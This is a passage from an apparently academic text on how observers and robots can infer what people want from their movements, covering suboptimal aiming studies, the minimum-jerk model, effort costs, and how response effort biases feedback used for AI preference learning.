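In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2016), fifteen people tried to press a button 2.3 seconds after a signal. An early press earned more points the closer it came to that time, up to 100, but a late press earned nothing and set off an unpleasant alarm. The best plan was therefore to aim early, by an amount that depended on how much the person's timing varied.

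The participants made 2,250 presses over nine days. Their timing became steadier until about the fourth day, but ten of the fifteen were still aiming at the wrong time on the last day. Some consistently aimed too late, which risked the alarm, and others too early. A person's error on the first day was a good predictor of their error on the ninth, with a regression slope of 0.70, where zero would mean the early errors had no bearing on the later ones. When a late press earned as much as one that was early by the same amount, participants showed no significant bias on the first day.

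The task requires people to know their own variability precisely. Ota and colleagues calculated that mistaking a 4% chance of being late for a 3% chance would move the best time by 57 milliseconds. They therefore considered that people might misjudge their variability, but a follow-up experiment suggests that better information about it would not be enough.

In the follow-up, *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (Ota, Shinya and colleagues, 2019), people reached towards a line on a screen. They earned more points for stopping closer to the line and none for going over it. After every 50 reaches, eleven participants saw a plot of where all their recent reaches had ended, while ten others did not. Those who saw the plot aimed no better: their aim was off by an average of 3.9 mm, compared with 3.0 mm for the others, and the difference was not significant.

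The participants then did a version without reaching, in which they slid a picture of scattered endpoints up the screen to where they thought it would earn the most. They still misplaced bell-shaped scatters but did better with flat ones, where the best answer is to put the edge on the line. Ota and colleagues suggest that people have trouble combining rewards with probabilities, even when they can see the probabilities.

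Some people seem to misjudge their own noise. Zhang and colleagues trained people to hit targets, then showed them pairs of shapes and asked which would be easier to hit. About half chose as if their variance were more than four times its true value, in effect picking whichever shape had the larger area. If the woman in the example believed her variance was four times its true value, she would aim 9 mm from the centre. An observer who knew her true noise and assumed that she did too would then infer a penalty of 1,295 times G. This is the same error as before, except that she is now the one who is wrong about her noise.

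People can also judge the amount of their noise correctly but misjudge its direction. In the experiment with drifting stripes, participants became less accurate only from side to side, yet they shifted their aim by the same distance whether the red circle was beside the green one or above it. They kept doing this through more than 900 reaches. Their aim points would have earned 97% of the possible maximum without the stripes, but only 72% with them. Hudson and colleagues found that people behaved as though their noise were equal in all directions, at the average of the horizontal and vertical variances.

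The strip formula gives a rough idea of how much this could mislead an observer who measured the noise correctly in each direction. On average, the eight affected people had about 2.5 times as much variance horizontally as vertically. If a person with this scatter planned as if the variance in each direction were the average of the two, and every penalty was five times the reward, the observer would infer a penalty of 2.5 times the reward for sideways errors and 22 times the reward for upward errors.

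Children's aim shows a more consistent bias. Dekker and Nardini (2015), in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, gave a version of the circle task to 48 children aged 6 to 11 and 15 adults. The adults' average aim was close to the best, but the children aimed too near the penalty circle. In the hardest condition, six- and seven-year-olds won only about 40% of the points that the best aim would have earned, while adults won over 90%.

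An observer who assumed optimal aiming would conclude that the children minded losing points less than the adults did, but separate tests didn't support this. When asked, children of all ages treated losing five points once as about equal to losing one point five times, and they were no more overconfident than adults about their chances of hitting a target. Dekker and Nardini suggest that children may not yet be able to combine values and probabilities when they plan a movement, or may choose between movements by a different criterion. That criterion could include a liking for risk, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the children were making a mistake.

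The information people receive about their results matters too. Wolf and colleagues had 120 people make quick eye movements to a bar. Landing on one half earned points and landing on the other half lost them. Both the gains and the losses increased towards the middle of the bar, and the losses were twice as large. Some participants saw where their eyes had landed and others saw their score, either after each movement or as a summary of the last 30.

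People who saw their score after each movement did best and differed least from one another, but they still tended to aim too close to the losing half. Their aim would have been nearer to optimal if the losses had been no larger than the gains, so an observer who assumed optimal aiming would underestimate the size of the losses. In a second block, the experimenters added random errors to the feedback, which made everyone's eye movements seem less accurate. The best aim moved away from the middle by about 0.25 degrees, but people moved theirs by only 0.09.

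### Correcting for imperfect aim

These departures matter because a small error in a person's aim barely affects their result but greatly changes the observer's estimate. In the message example, aiming 1 mm too close to the delete area or 1 mm too far away reduces the woman's average result by only about 1%, so she has little reason to correct the error and might never notice it. But an observer who assumes that her aim is optimal will infer a penalty of 1.7 times G in the first case and 12.4 times G in the second.

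High earnings are therefore weak evidence that a person aims optimally. Zhang and colleagues simulated someone in the 2003 circle experiment who believed her endpoints were spread evenly over a disc, when they followed a bell curve. Her aim was off by less than 1 mm on average, and she earned 97% of the maximum. Researchers could not have detected such an error from the participants' winnings in that experiment.

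One remedy is to apply the Boltzmann-rational model to the choice of aim point, using each aim point's average result as its reward. If G is 1 and beta is 2, an aim point 1 mm too close to the delete area is only about 2% less likely than the best one. The observer then treats a small shift as weak evidence about the penalty and still considers a wide range of penalties plausible.

This works for errors that vary at random from one trial to the next. But an observer who treats each trial as an independent choice counts every repetition of a lasting bias as new evidence. The participants in the nine-day experiment made the same kind of error day after day. If someone always aimed too close to the delete area, the observer would become steadily more confident in a penalty that is too low.

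The observer could instead assume that each person has a constant bias and estimate it from a task with known rewards. In the timing task, for example, the observer could expect someone who always aimed 50 milliseconds too late to do something similar when the rewards were unknown. The calibration task would have to resemble the real one closely. A bias measured while people see their scores may not hold when they don't. The efficiency of people's aim also fell by a quarter when the drifting stripes increased their side-to-side scatter.

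An observer can estimate the bias accurately and still not know whether to correct it. Ota and colleagues could explain their participants' timing by supposing either that people valued high scores out of proportion to the points or that they misjudged their own variability, and the data could not separate the two. A robot acting for such a person should respect a taste for high scores, because it is part of what the person wants, but should correct a misjudgement of variability.

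A task where the experimenter controls the noise can remove part of this ambiguity. *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game* (Määttänen, Palomäki and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Helsinki Aiming Task, in which players use a mouse to aim a simulated gun and the computer adds a random error to each shot. Shots earn more the closer they land to a penalty area. Players became more cautious when the penalty was larger or the gun less accurate. Differences in motor skill can't explain where a player aims, but players have to learn the gun's accuracy from their results, so they can still misjudge it.

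A robot with steadier hands than the demonstrator can aim well even if it is quite uncertain about the penalty. If its noise is 1 mm, its best aim on the message screen is between 0.05 and 0.13 mm from the centre of the strip for any penalty from 1.7 to 12.4 times G. The penalty matters much more when the robot decides whether to act at all. Suppose a fault in the screen means any touch might delete the message instead of sending it. The robot should press only if the chance of deletion is below 37% with a penalty of 1.7 times G, or below about 7% with a penalty of 12.4 times G.

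## Smooth movement and the minimum-jerk model

When a person reaches for something, the hand starts slowly, moves fastest around the middle of the reach and slows before it arrives. The best-known description of this pattern is the minimum-jerk model, which Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan published in 1985. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a passenger feels it as a lurch when a driver brakes suddenly. According to the model, people move their hands in the way that minimizes the total squared jerk.

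Almost every reach starts slowly, so a slow start is weak evidence of what the person wants. An observer who doesn't expect it can mistake it for hesitation or predict the wrong target.

### The smoothest reach

For a hand at position x, the model minimises

$$\int_0^{d} \left(\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right)^2 dt$$

where d is the duration of the movement. *Invariant properties* of human reaching follow from the solution, which *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives as

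$$x(t) = x_0 + (x_f - x_0)(10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5)$$

Here x₀ is the starting point, x_f is the target, and u is the fraction of the movement time that has elapsed. The hand's speed follows a symmetrical bell-shaped curve that peaks halfway through at 1.875 times the average speed. The curve has the same shape for every distance and duration.

Flash and Hogan compared the model with recordings of people moving one hand in a horizontal plane. When the hand moved directly from one point to another, its path was roughly straight and its speed followed the bell-shaped curve. When it moved through an intermediate point or around an obstacle, it slowed down where the path bent most, as the model predicts. The model describes only the hand, so an observer can use it without knowing about the person's muscles or the weight of their arm.

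### Predicting the wrong target

Suppose a man reaches for a mug 300 mm away and takes 600 milliseconds. His hand moves at 0.5 m per second on average and 0.94 m per second at its fastest. After 150 milliseconds, a quarter of the total time, it has covered only 31 mm. An observer who knows the duration but assumes constant speed would multiply 31 mm by four and estimate that the mug is 124 mm away. The table shows how this estimate changes during the reach.

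| Time since the start | Distance covered | Estimated distance to the mug, assuming constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 2.6 mm | 26 mm |
| 150 ms | 31 mm | 124 mm |
| 300 ms | 150 mm | 300 mm |
| 450 ms | 269 mm | 359 mm |
| 600 ms | 300 mm | 300 mm |

If there is a second mug 150 mm away, the observer, who assumes constant speed, will pick the wrong one. After 150 milliseconds, the observer expects the hand to be at 38 mm if the man wants the nearer mug, or at 75 mm if he wants the further one. The hand is at 31 mm, so the observer concludes that he wants the nearer mug. With the same duration for both movements, the minimum-jerk model predicts 16 mm for the nearer mug and 31 mm for the further one, which suggests that he wants the further mug.

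This overstates how easy the choice is, because people reach nearer targets sooner. If the man took only 500 milliseconds to reach the nearer mug, his hand would have moved 24 mm after 150 milliseconds. The two predictions are then only about 7 mm apart, and ordinary variation between reaches could hide the difference.

Early predictions of where a reach will end depend heavily on its duration, which an observer watching live doesn't know. If the hand has moved 31 mm after 150 milliseconds, an observer who expects the reach to take 500 milliseconds will place the mug 190 mm from the start, while one who expects 700 milliseconds will place it at 447 mm. In principle, the observer can work out the duration from the hand's speed, since only one combination of distance and duration fits the elapsed time, position and speed. But overestimating the speed by 5% at 150 milliseconds more than doubles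 the estimated distance, from 300 mm to 626 mm. Halfway through the reach, the same error gives an estimate of 337 mm.

*The Effects of Reducing Preparation Time* describes a way to calculate the rest of a movement from the hand's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk at a single moment, along with the time remaining. The method assumes that the rest of the movement will be as smooth as possible. If the person is following a minimum-jerk plan, the calculated movement matches the real one, whichever moment it starts from. The method works on finished recordings, where the time remaining is known. A robot using it during a reach would have to estimate that time.

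People seem to make up for the shortage of early information by relying on what they expect. Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, had one person hand wooden cubes to another across a table. When the giver handed over the cube at a natural place between them, the receiver started reaching 0.23 seconds after the giver lifted it. The delay rose to 0.53 seconds when the handover place was 20 cm to one side.

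The giver's movement took about 1.04 seconds in the first case. The minimum-jerk formula implies that the giver's hand had covered about 8% of the distance when the receiver started. If the movement to the side took equally long, the hand had covered just over half the distance when the receiver started in that case. Huber and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the receiver combines prior expectations with evidence from the moving hand. A robot could do the same by giving more weight to likely targets early in a reach and more to the movement later.

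### When people depart from the model

Real speed curves are often lopsided. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) recorded 2,000 pointing movements, in which the hand reached its top speed after 42% of the movement time on average. If each half of the bell-shaped curve is only stretched or compressed in time, the hand has covered 42% of the distance by then. For a target 300 mm away, that is 126 mm, so an observer who assumed the hand was halfway at top speed would double it and place the target at 252 mm.

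The minimum-jerk model fits a movement less well when the movement includes corrections. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) found that people using a mouse moved quickly towards the target and then made small corrections. A single minimum-jerk curve fitted to the whole movement was too slow at the start. Fitting the curve to only the first rapid movement worked much better, but did not explain the corrections.

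If the man reaching for the mug spent 400 milliseconds on a fast first movement and 200 milliseconds correcting it, his hand would cover 83 mm in the first 150 milliseconds. An observer who expected one smooth movement lasting 600 milliseconds would place the mug almost 800 mm away.

*Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation with Human Motor Control Objectives and Multi-component Reaching Strategies* (2024) criticises minimum-jerk methods for leaving out random variation, lopsided speed curves and the trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of moving. It replaces them with a model of human motor control that a robot can use to plan its movements and to infer a person's goal.

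Another option is to learn the cost function from recordings. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016) does this for people who share a workspace, and repeatedly recalculates the rest of the reach from the person's current posture. It predicted reaches better than the baseline methods when a person worked beside a robot. A learned cost function can mix what people want with what is easy for their bodies. This may not matter for prediction, but it does matter if a robot uses the function as its own reward.

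*Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) aims to predict both a movement and the action it belongs to early enough for a robot to help. The reaches used to test it came from a simulated arm following optimal trajectories, so good results on them would not show that the method can handle the ways people depart from such trajectories.

### Mistaking smoothness for hesitation or avoidance

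An observer who expects a hand to move at its average speed from the start could think that someone who wants the mug is reluctant to take it. At the average speed of 0.5 m per second, the man's hand would have covered the first 31 mm in 62 milliseconds, but it took 150. The observer might attribute the extra 88 milliseconds to doubt. A robot that made the same mistake and offered help whenever someone seemed to hesitate would interrupt at the start of every reach.

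The mistake gets worse when the target is harder to hit. If a second mug at the same distance has a handle an eighth as wide, Fitts' law adds three bits of difficulty. At 100 milliseconds per bit, the reach takes 900 milliseconds, and the hand covers only 11 mm in the first 150 milliseconds. An observer who judged eagerness by the start of a reach would conclude that the man wanted the second mug much less than the first.

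The observer can correct for differences in duration by stretching or shrinking the recordings to the same length before comparing them. Two minimum-jerk reaches over the same distance then look identical. But a person who hesitates may pause or restart partway through, which changes the shape of the speed curve.

Smoothness also affects the path. Suppose the man taps a card reader on his way to the mug, halfway across and 100 mm further forward. The smoothest movement through that point has no sharp corner, and swings up to 22 mm outside the straight lines that join his starting point, the card reader and the mug. An observer who expects people to take the shortest route might infer from the swing that he dislikes the places along those lines.

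An observer who doesn't know that the card reader matters could make the bigger mistake of reading the whole 100 mm detour as an attempt to avoid the middle of the table. A robot with that reward might refuse to put a plate there. The shape of the curve may not show whether the man was moving through a point or around an obstacle, because Flash and Hogan found the same features in both kinds of movement. If he goes straight to the mug once the card reader is removed, he probably wasn't avoiding anything.

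The hand can follow a curved path even in a direct reach. *An Optimization-Based Model for Full-body Reaching Movements* (2011) averaged the movements of 15 people who reached with the whole body. Their hand paths were clearly curved when seen from the side or the front, but much straighter from above. Minimum jerk predicts straight paths, so an observer who used it as the body model might infer an obstacle that wasn't there.

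*An Experimental Validation and Comparison of Reaching Motion Models for Unconstrained Handovers* (2021) describes a simple fix that uses one minimum-jerk movement for height and another, with a different duration, for horizontal motion. The combined path is closer to the curve people make when they hand something over.

### Why movements are smooth

The minimum-jerk model can describe a reach accurately even if people don't care about jerk. The reason for the smoothness matters when a robot acts on the inferred reward. If a demonstrator moves smoothly because his mug is full, the robot should move smoothly too, but if the smoothness comes from how his muscles work, the robot can start and stop as abruptly as its motors allow.

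Uno, Kawato and Suzuki proposed in 1989 that people minimise changes in torque, the turning force at each joint. In their model, the path depends on the arm's physical properties. *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters* (Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara, 2026) studies how changing these properties affects the path. An observer needs to know more about the body to use this model than to use minimum jerk.

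Harris and Wolpert's theory, by contrast, explains smoothness as a by-product of accuracy, because signal-dependent noise makes abrupt movements less accurate. Researchers are still proposing other explanations, such as Katayama's (2025) suggestion, in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, that people minimise changes in muscle stress.

The body may also turn a plan that does not minimise jerk into a movement that looks as if it does. Tiseo, Charitos and Mistry (2020), in *Theoretical Evidence Supporting Harmonic Reaching Trajectories*, simulated a three-segment arm and gave it plans built from harmonic curves, which are smooth but do not minimise jerk. The arm's movements resembled minimum-jerk movements, even without noise or delays. Such movements therefore need not come from minimum-jerk plans, though a simulation can't show how people plan.

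Ordinary reaches are a poor way to choose between these theories. Berret and colleagues note that minimum jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all give acceptable predictions for horizontal point-to-point reaches. Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020), in *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, simulated such reaches and found that almost every cost function they tried produced a straight path and a bell-shaped speed curve.

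### Pointing at a bar

Berret and colleagues designed a task that leaves more of the movement up to the person. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 m tall, looked at it, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip. They could touch it at any height. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures.

Although no height was better than another, most people kept returning to the same part of the bar from a given posture. An observer who ignored the body would conclude that they wanted to touch it there. Comparing postures helps correct this mistake, because someone who wanted a particular height would aim for it from every posture. The average height changed with the starting posture, but it didn't differ significantly among three of the five postures. An observer who saw only those three could still mistake an easy place to touch for a preferred one.

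Berret and colleagues then used inverse optimal control to find the mixture of eight possible cost functions that best reproduced each person's average paths. Mechanical energy (the total work done at the joints) made up about 40% of the total cost, and joint smoothness (low acceleration and jerk in the joint angles) made up about 35%. Minimising hand jerk fitted the paths moderately well, and minimising torque change fitted them poorly.

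From two of the postures, people's fingers followed paths that arched slightly upwards. Joint smoothness alone predicted paths that sagged and energy alone exaggerated the arch, but a mixture of these two main costs came close to the real shape because their errors offset each other. Joint smoothness alone predicted the height of the touch better, with an average error of about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy alone.

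Energy may matter less in other tasks. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* found that a cost based only on the arm's motion predicted hand positions with an average error of 6.2 cm, not significantly different from the 5.5 cm for a composite cost. A cost based only on energy had an error of 15.5 cm.

Two people in the bar task behaved differently from the rest. One touched places all over the bar, and the other became much more variable halfway through. For both, the method found no energy cost, and it fitted their movements worse than those of every other participant but one. Berret and colleagues attribute this behaviour to unusual motivations or intentions. If they are right, a difference in what these two people wanted appeared in the results as a difference in energy cost, which is the reverse of the usual goal misreading.

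### Three analyses of the same movements

Later studies of these recordings reached different conclusions about what people minimise. Wochner and colleagues used data from 17 people and replaced Berret's simple joint torques with a simulated arm that had six muscles. Minimising a mixture of jerk and energy still gave the best path, but the speeds were wrong. They had to penalise muscle activation as well to get a realistic speed curve. The inferred objective therefore depended on the body model, even though the movements were the same.

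In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used data from 15 people and let the weights on seven cost functions change during the movement. Joint acceleration dominated, especially near the start and end, while torque change contributed in the middle. Energy mattered little. The seven cost functions did not include jerk, so the study did not directly test the minimum-jerk model.

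The next table gives the average errors in the predicted joint angles. The last two figures are averages over the five postures.

| Weights on the costs | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fixed during the movement, from Berret and colleagues | 15.4 degrees |
| Changing, fitted to each person and posture | 9.6 degrees |
| Changing, fitted to each person for all postures | about 12.5 degrees |
| Changing, one set for everyone and all postures | about 12.5 degrees |

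The paper reports a 27% lower error for the single set of weights, but this figure appears to rest on a copying mistake. The paper gives the same overall error, 11.17 degrees, for the last two cases, and this is also the result for one posture in the case fitted to each person and posture. Averaging the five postures gives a reduction of about 20%. Most of the improvement comes from two postures. The error fell by half for one posture but by only 4% for another.

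Using one set of weights for everyone was about as accurate as fitting each person separately. This is encouraging for a robot that has to watch strangers, but the shared weights came from movements by all 15 people, so the result does not show how well they would work for someone new. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) tested weights learned from one person on one other person. The error was 8.2 degrees with weights that changed over eight stages and 11.5 degrees with fixed weights.

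On the movements used for learning, the 2025 method had an error of 5.6 degrees with eight stages and 10.4 degrees with fixed weights. Even the fixed-weight error is lower than the 15.4 degrees in the table, so some of the later improvement may come from the fitting method and not from letting the weights change. The comparison is rough because the 2025 weights came from only one person.

Mehrdad and colleagues argue that Berret's weights predict the joint angles too poorly to show that energy matters, since many other weightings could predict them equally well. But Berret and colleagues judged fit by comparing the paths of the hand, partly because velocities are noisier, while Mehrdad and colleagues fitted joint angles and velocities together. The two groups may therefore disagree about what people minimise partly because they disagree about which features of a movement a model should reproduce.

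Weights that change over time also make it harder to separate the body from the goal. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the weight on acceleration rises at the end because people need to stop precisely. That need comes partly from the task. A robot that attributed the whole weight to the body could ignore the demonstrator's wish to touch the bar gently or accurately, but if it attributed all of it to what the demonstrator wants, it would copy a slow approach that it might not need.

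An observer can judge whether someone cares about the height at which they touch the bar without settling which cost function is correct. The observer predicts the height the person's body would lead them to touch if they had no preference, then compares it with the height they actually touched. The best model in Berret's comparison was wrong by about 5 cm on average, so a 5 cm difference would be weak evidence of a preference. A 30 cm difference that appeared from every starting posture would be much stronger evidence that the person wanted to touch the bar where they did.

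## Effort: a bodily limit or part of what the person wants?

A tremor changes where a person's hand lands, but it isn't part of what they want. Effort is harder to classify because people will give up other things to avoid the strain of a movement, as they give up money to save time. But a machine that does the task for them spares them that strain, so their dislike of it may not belong in the machine's goal.

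The person with the sore shoulder in the earlier example prefers the mug on the top shelf but often takes the one on the counter because reaching up hurts. An observer who allows for the effort can infer that preference. But a robot that correctly learns the person's penalty for reaching up will still bring the counter mug if it applies that penalty to its own arm, even though it can reach up without hurting anyone.

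Effort is also subjective, as a preference is. Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, distinguish the energy a movement uses from how much the person minds using it. According to *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making*, people who are used to a certain level of effort when reaching care more about avoiding an increase than about getting a reduction. An observer therefore can't tell how much a person minds a movement by measuring the physical work alone.

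### If moving were free

One way to classify effort is to ask whether the person would make the same choice if moving took no effort. This free-movement test works well for the mugs. The person with the sore shoulder would take the mug on the top shelf, so the robot should fetch that one. It also works for a woman who washes up after lunch but leaves the dishes when she is tired at ten at night. She would wash up at night too if it took no effort, so a robot can infer that she wants clean dishes.

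The test fails when the robot hands something to a person. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues want a robot to learn which postures a person finds comfortable by handing over objects in different positions and observing the response. If moving took no effort, the person would have no reason to care where the robot held the object, so applying the test would discard the preferences the robot needs to learn.

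Pain causes a similar problem. A robot helping the person with the sore shoulder into a coat should not lift that arm high, even though the person would be willing to lift it if it didn't hurt. Fatigue raises a further difficulty because it affects more than how hard it is to move. At ten at night the woman may also want quiet, which a robot clattering the plates would disturb. The test doesn't specify whether to imagine her tired but able to move freely, or not tired at all.

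Some people want the effort itself. Hagura, Esmaily and Bahrami (2023), in *Does decision confidence reflect effort?*, describe an "effort paradox" in which people usually avoid effort but also choose to climb mountains. People also find it easier to raise money for a charity triathlon than for a ticket to a charity cocktail party. A climber might lose interest in a mountain that took no effort to climb. The free-movement test would then attribute her climbing to a bodily limit, even though the effort is part of what she wants.

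The free-movement test is hard to apply, as laziness shows. Suppose a healthy man never tidies his desk. He may want a tidy desk but not enough to tidy it, or he may like having his papers spread out. The test separates these explanations in principle, but the observer never sees what he would do if tidying took no effort.

### Whose body will do the work

Another approach is to ask whose body will carry out the task. The robot then counts any effort the person will still have to make and ignores the effort it takes over. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot should serve a person's reward without adopting it as its own, since a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should not want coffee itself. By the same reasoning, a robot that learns that reaching up hurts someone has no reason to avoid reaching up itself.

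In their model the reward can depend separately on the state of the world, the human's action and the robot's action. This makes it possible to attach effort to the human's action alone:

$$R = v(s) - e(a^{H})$$

Here v(s) is the value of the outcome to the person, and e(a^H) is the effort of whatever the person still has to do. Suppose the top-shelf mug is worth 1 to the person with the sore shoulder. If the robot fetches it and holds it at waist height, where taking it requires an effort of 0.1, the total is 0.9. If the robot holds it at shoulder height, where the effort is 0.8, the total is 0.2. If the robot's reward left out effort, both positions would score 1.

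The table applies this test to the four cases.

| What the observer sees | If the robot does the task | If the person still does part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a sore shoulder avoids the top shelf | Fetch the mug they like best from any shelf | Don't make them reach up |
| A tired woman leaves the dishes at night | Wash them, if the noise won't bother her | Don't ask her to dry them until morning |
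| Someone prefers to take objects at waist height | Hold tools at any height while working alone | Hand objects over at waist height |
| A lazy man never tidies his desk | Tidy it, if he wants it tidy | Don't rely on him to file papers every evening |

Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, designed a robot that keeps the receiver's effort low. It avoids gripping the part of the object that the person will need to hold, and offers the object as close to the person's hand as it safely can. In a simulated human arm, the average effort was 12 newton metres with their method, compared with 20 for a method that holds the object 50 cm from the person's body and 39 for one that holds it 75 cm away.

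They then showed video clips of all three methods to 259 people, 71 of whom reported some impaired arm mobility. Those 71 were more inclined than the others to favour the low-effort method. The methods also differed in how the robot gripped the object, and participants only watched the handovers, so the ratings don't isolate the effort of reaching. They do suggest that a robot that learned where to hold objects from able-bodied people would serve people with impaired arms badly.

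Asking whose body will do the work also gives the right answer for the climber. Her e(a^H) is negative because she enjoys the effort, and she gains nothing if a robot climbs the mountain instead.

The test is less clear when the robot decides how to divide the work. A man relearning to use his arm after a stroke may find every reach unpleasant, and a robot that minimised his effort would do all his reaching for him. But he may also want to recover, which takes practice. The robot has to include the later benefit of practice in the value of the outcome, and it can't learn that benefit from his reluctance to reach.

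The robot also does not remove every burden that looks like effort. *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* notes that people judge longer-lasting movements as more effortful, regardless of distance. *The value of time in the invigoration of human movements* describes a common model in which people choose their speed by balancing a cost of time against a cost of movement. If the person with the sore shoulder avoids the top shelf partly because reaching it is slow, a slow robot will still leave them waiting.

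Laziness is also a hard case for the test. A robot that plans exercise for the man with the untidy desk should expect him to dislike a run at six in the morning, since his own body has to do it. But he may wish he disliked it less. The test counts his reluctance in full because it can't detect whether he endorses it.

Both tests also assume that effort only adds a penalty to each option, without changing how the person sees the options. Experiments on simple visual judgements cast doubt on this.

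### How effort changes judgements

Most of these experiments use a cloud of dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right, the rest move at random, and people report the shared direction by moving a hand. The correct answer doesn't depend on how hard the hand movement is.

In *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, Marcos, Cos and colleagues (2015) relied on the fact that an arm is easier to move in some directions than in others. Eleven people first chose freely between two targets, picking one of them 52% of the time when it was the easier one to reach and 44% when it was the harder one. When some of the same people then used the targets to report which way a set of dots was moving, they favoured the easier movement even though this made them less accurate. Swapping which target was easier had the same effect on their choices as making about 6.6% more of the dots move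 in one direction.

Marcos and colleagues gave people a third target to choose when they were unsure, and it took less effort than either of the others. This counts against the explanation that people were saving themselves trouble when unsure. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis covered only seven people and excluded an eighth whose free choices had shown no sensitivity to effort.

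Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017), in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, hid the difference in effort. Ten people held a robotic handle in each hand and moved the left one to report leftward motion and the right one to report rightward motion. Both handles began with a resistance of 0.10 Ns/cm, or 0.10 newtons for each centimetre per second of speed. The left handle's resistance then rose slightly with each movement until it reached 0.18 Ns/cm. At that level, moving at 40 cm per second meant overcoming 7.2 newtons with the left hand and 4 with the right. The analysis left out people who clearly noticed the change.

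People became less willing to report leftward motion. The point at which they answered "left" and "right" equally often shifted by 4.3%, so they treated a display with slightly more leftward than rightward motion as evenly balanced. In a second experiment, the resistance rose while people followed arrows, with no dots to judge, and their later judgements of the dots shifted by about the same amount.

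The third experiment tested whether people would show the bias when they answered aloud. Fourteen new participants alternated between ten answers by hand and ten by voice. Their hand answers shifted by 7.1% and their spoken answers by 3.0%, although both directions took equal effort to say. In a fourth experiment, people said "yes" or "no" when asked whether they saw motion in a given direction. They needed more evidence to say "yes" to the direction whose hand movement had taken more effort, so the bias was not simply against the word "left".

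Hagura and colleagues looked for the source of the bias using a model in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches the threshold for one answer. The model best fitted the answers given by hand when the resistance moved the starting point away from the answer that took more effort and left the incoming evidence unchanged. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* describes the effect as a change in perception, but this result suggests that the resistance changed the decision instead. People apparently saw the dots the same way but needed more evidence before giving the answer that took more effort.

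The effect also occurs when people can see which response takes more effort. In *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues (2025) placed one response button 15.4 cm from the starting point and the other 38.5 cm away, in full view, and swapped the sides at random. People favoured the nearer button. When the near button changed sides, the balance point shifted by an average of 9.9% of the dots across 22 people. Hagura made only one side harder, so half of this shift, about 5%, is comparable to Hagura's 4.3%.

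In another task, 23 people judged which of two striped patterns was more upright. All of them showed the bias, with an average shift of 7.0 degrees. A follow-up with a third button for "I don't know" found a similar bias, so people weren't using the near button only when they were guessing. Puzzlingly, judgements of the dots still shifted by 3.1% in a control version where the buttons appeared only after people had started moving. Assarioti and colleagues attribute this to chance, and the shift was significantly larger when people could see the buttons in advance.

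Other experiments found no effect. Manzone and Welsh (2023), in *Explicit effort may not influence perceptuomotor decision-making*, attached a resistance band to people's wrists so that one answer always meant stretching it. None of their four experiments showed a bias away from that answer. In three of them, an equivalence test indicated that any effect was too small to matter, which is stronger evidence than not finding one.

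Assarioti and colleagues suggest that people in the band experiments may have adapted to extra effort that was always on the same side, or guessed the purpose of the experiments and resisted the bias. That would explain why a hidden resistance and a randomly changing distance both had an effect. But a longer reach also takes more time (442 milliseconds versus 199 in their experiment), so people may have been avoiding delay more than exertion.

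Hagura, Esmaily and Bahrami also reported a null result, but it conflicts less with the other results. Twenty people resisted a force of 6 newtons with the right hand while they judged the dots, and answered by pressing a key with the left. The force had no detectable effect on their accuracy, speed or confidence. The force was the same whichever answer they gave, so it gave them no reason to prefer one.

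### Feedback given by hand

An AI system can also learn what people want by asking them to compare options, and people usually answer with a movement, such as pressing a button or pushing a joystick. Suppose a woman watches pairs of robot movements and presses the left or right button to choose the one she prefers. The right button is further away, so reaching it takes an extra 0.1 of effort. With beta = 2, she presses the left button 55% of the time when she likes both movements equally. If the left button always selects a slow movement and the right button a fast one, then after a thousand such comparisons the system will assign a high probability to her preferring slow movements.

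Showing each kind of movement equally often on both sides removes most of the error. If the slow and fast movements are equally good, she now chooses each half the time. If one is truly worth 0.5 more, the system estimates a difference of 0.495, because the bias makes her answers slightly less consistent. Randomising the sides is harder when the buttons have fixed meanings, such as "approve" and "reject".

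The same layout can distort some people's feedback much more than others'. If reaching the far button takes a man with a weak arm 0.5 more units of effort than reaching the near one, he presses the near one 73% of the time when the options are equally good. A system that pools everyone's answers and uses the same body model for everyone will wrongly interpret his difficulty as a strong preference.

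Effort also affects the feedback that people don't give. If a man has to get out of his chair to stop a robot, and getting up has a utility of −0.4 for him, he will tend to put up with mistakes that bother him less than getting up does. A system that treats silence as approval will wrongly infer that he doesn't mind them.

Switching to spoken answers should help, but Hagura's third experiment suggests it may not help immediately if people have just been answering by hand. In the fourth experiment, the bias weakened over seven spoken answers, and Hagura and colleagues estimate it lasted 9 to 16 seconds. A short break before the spoken questions might therefore be enough.

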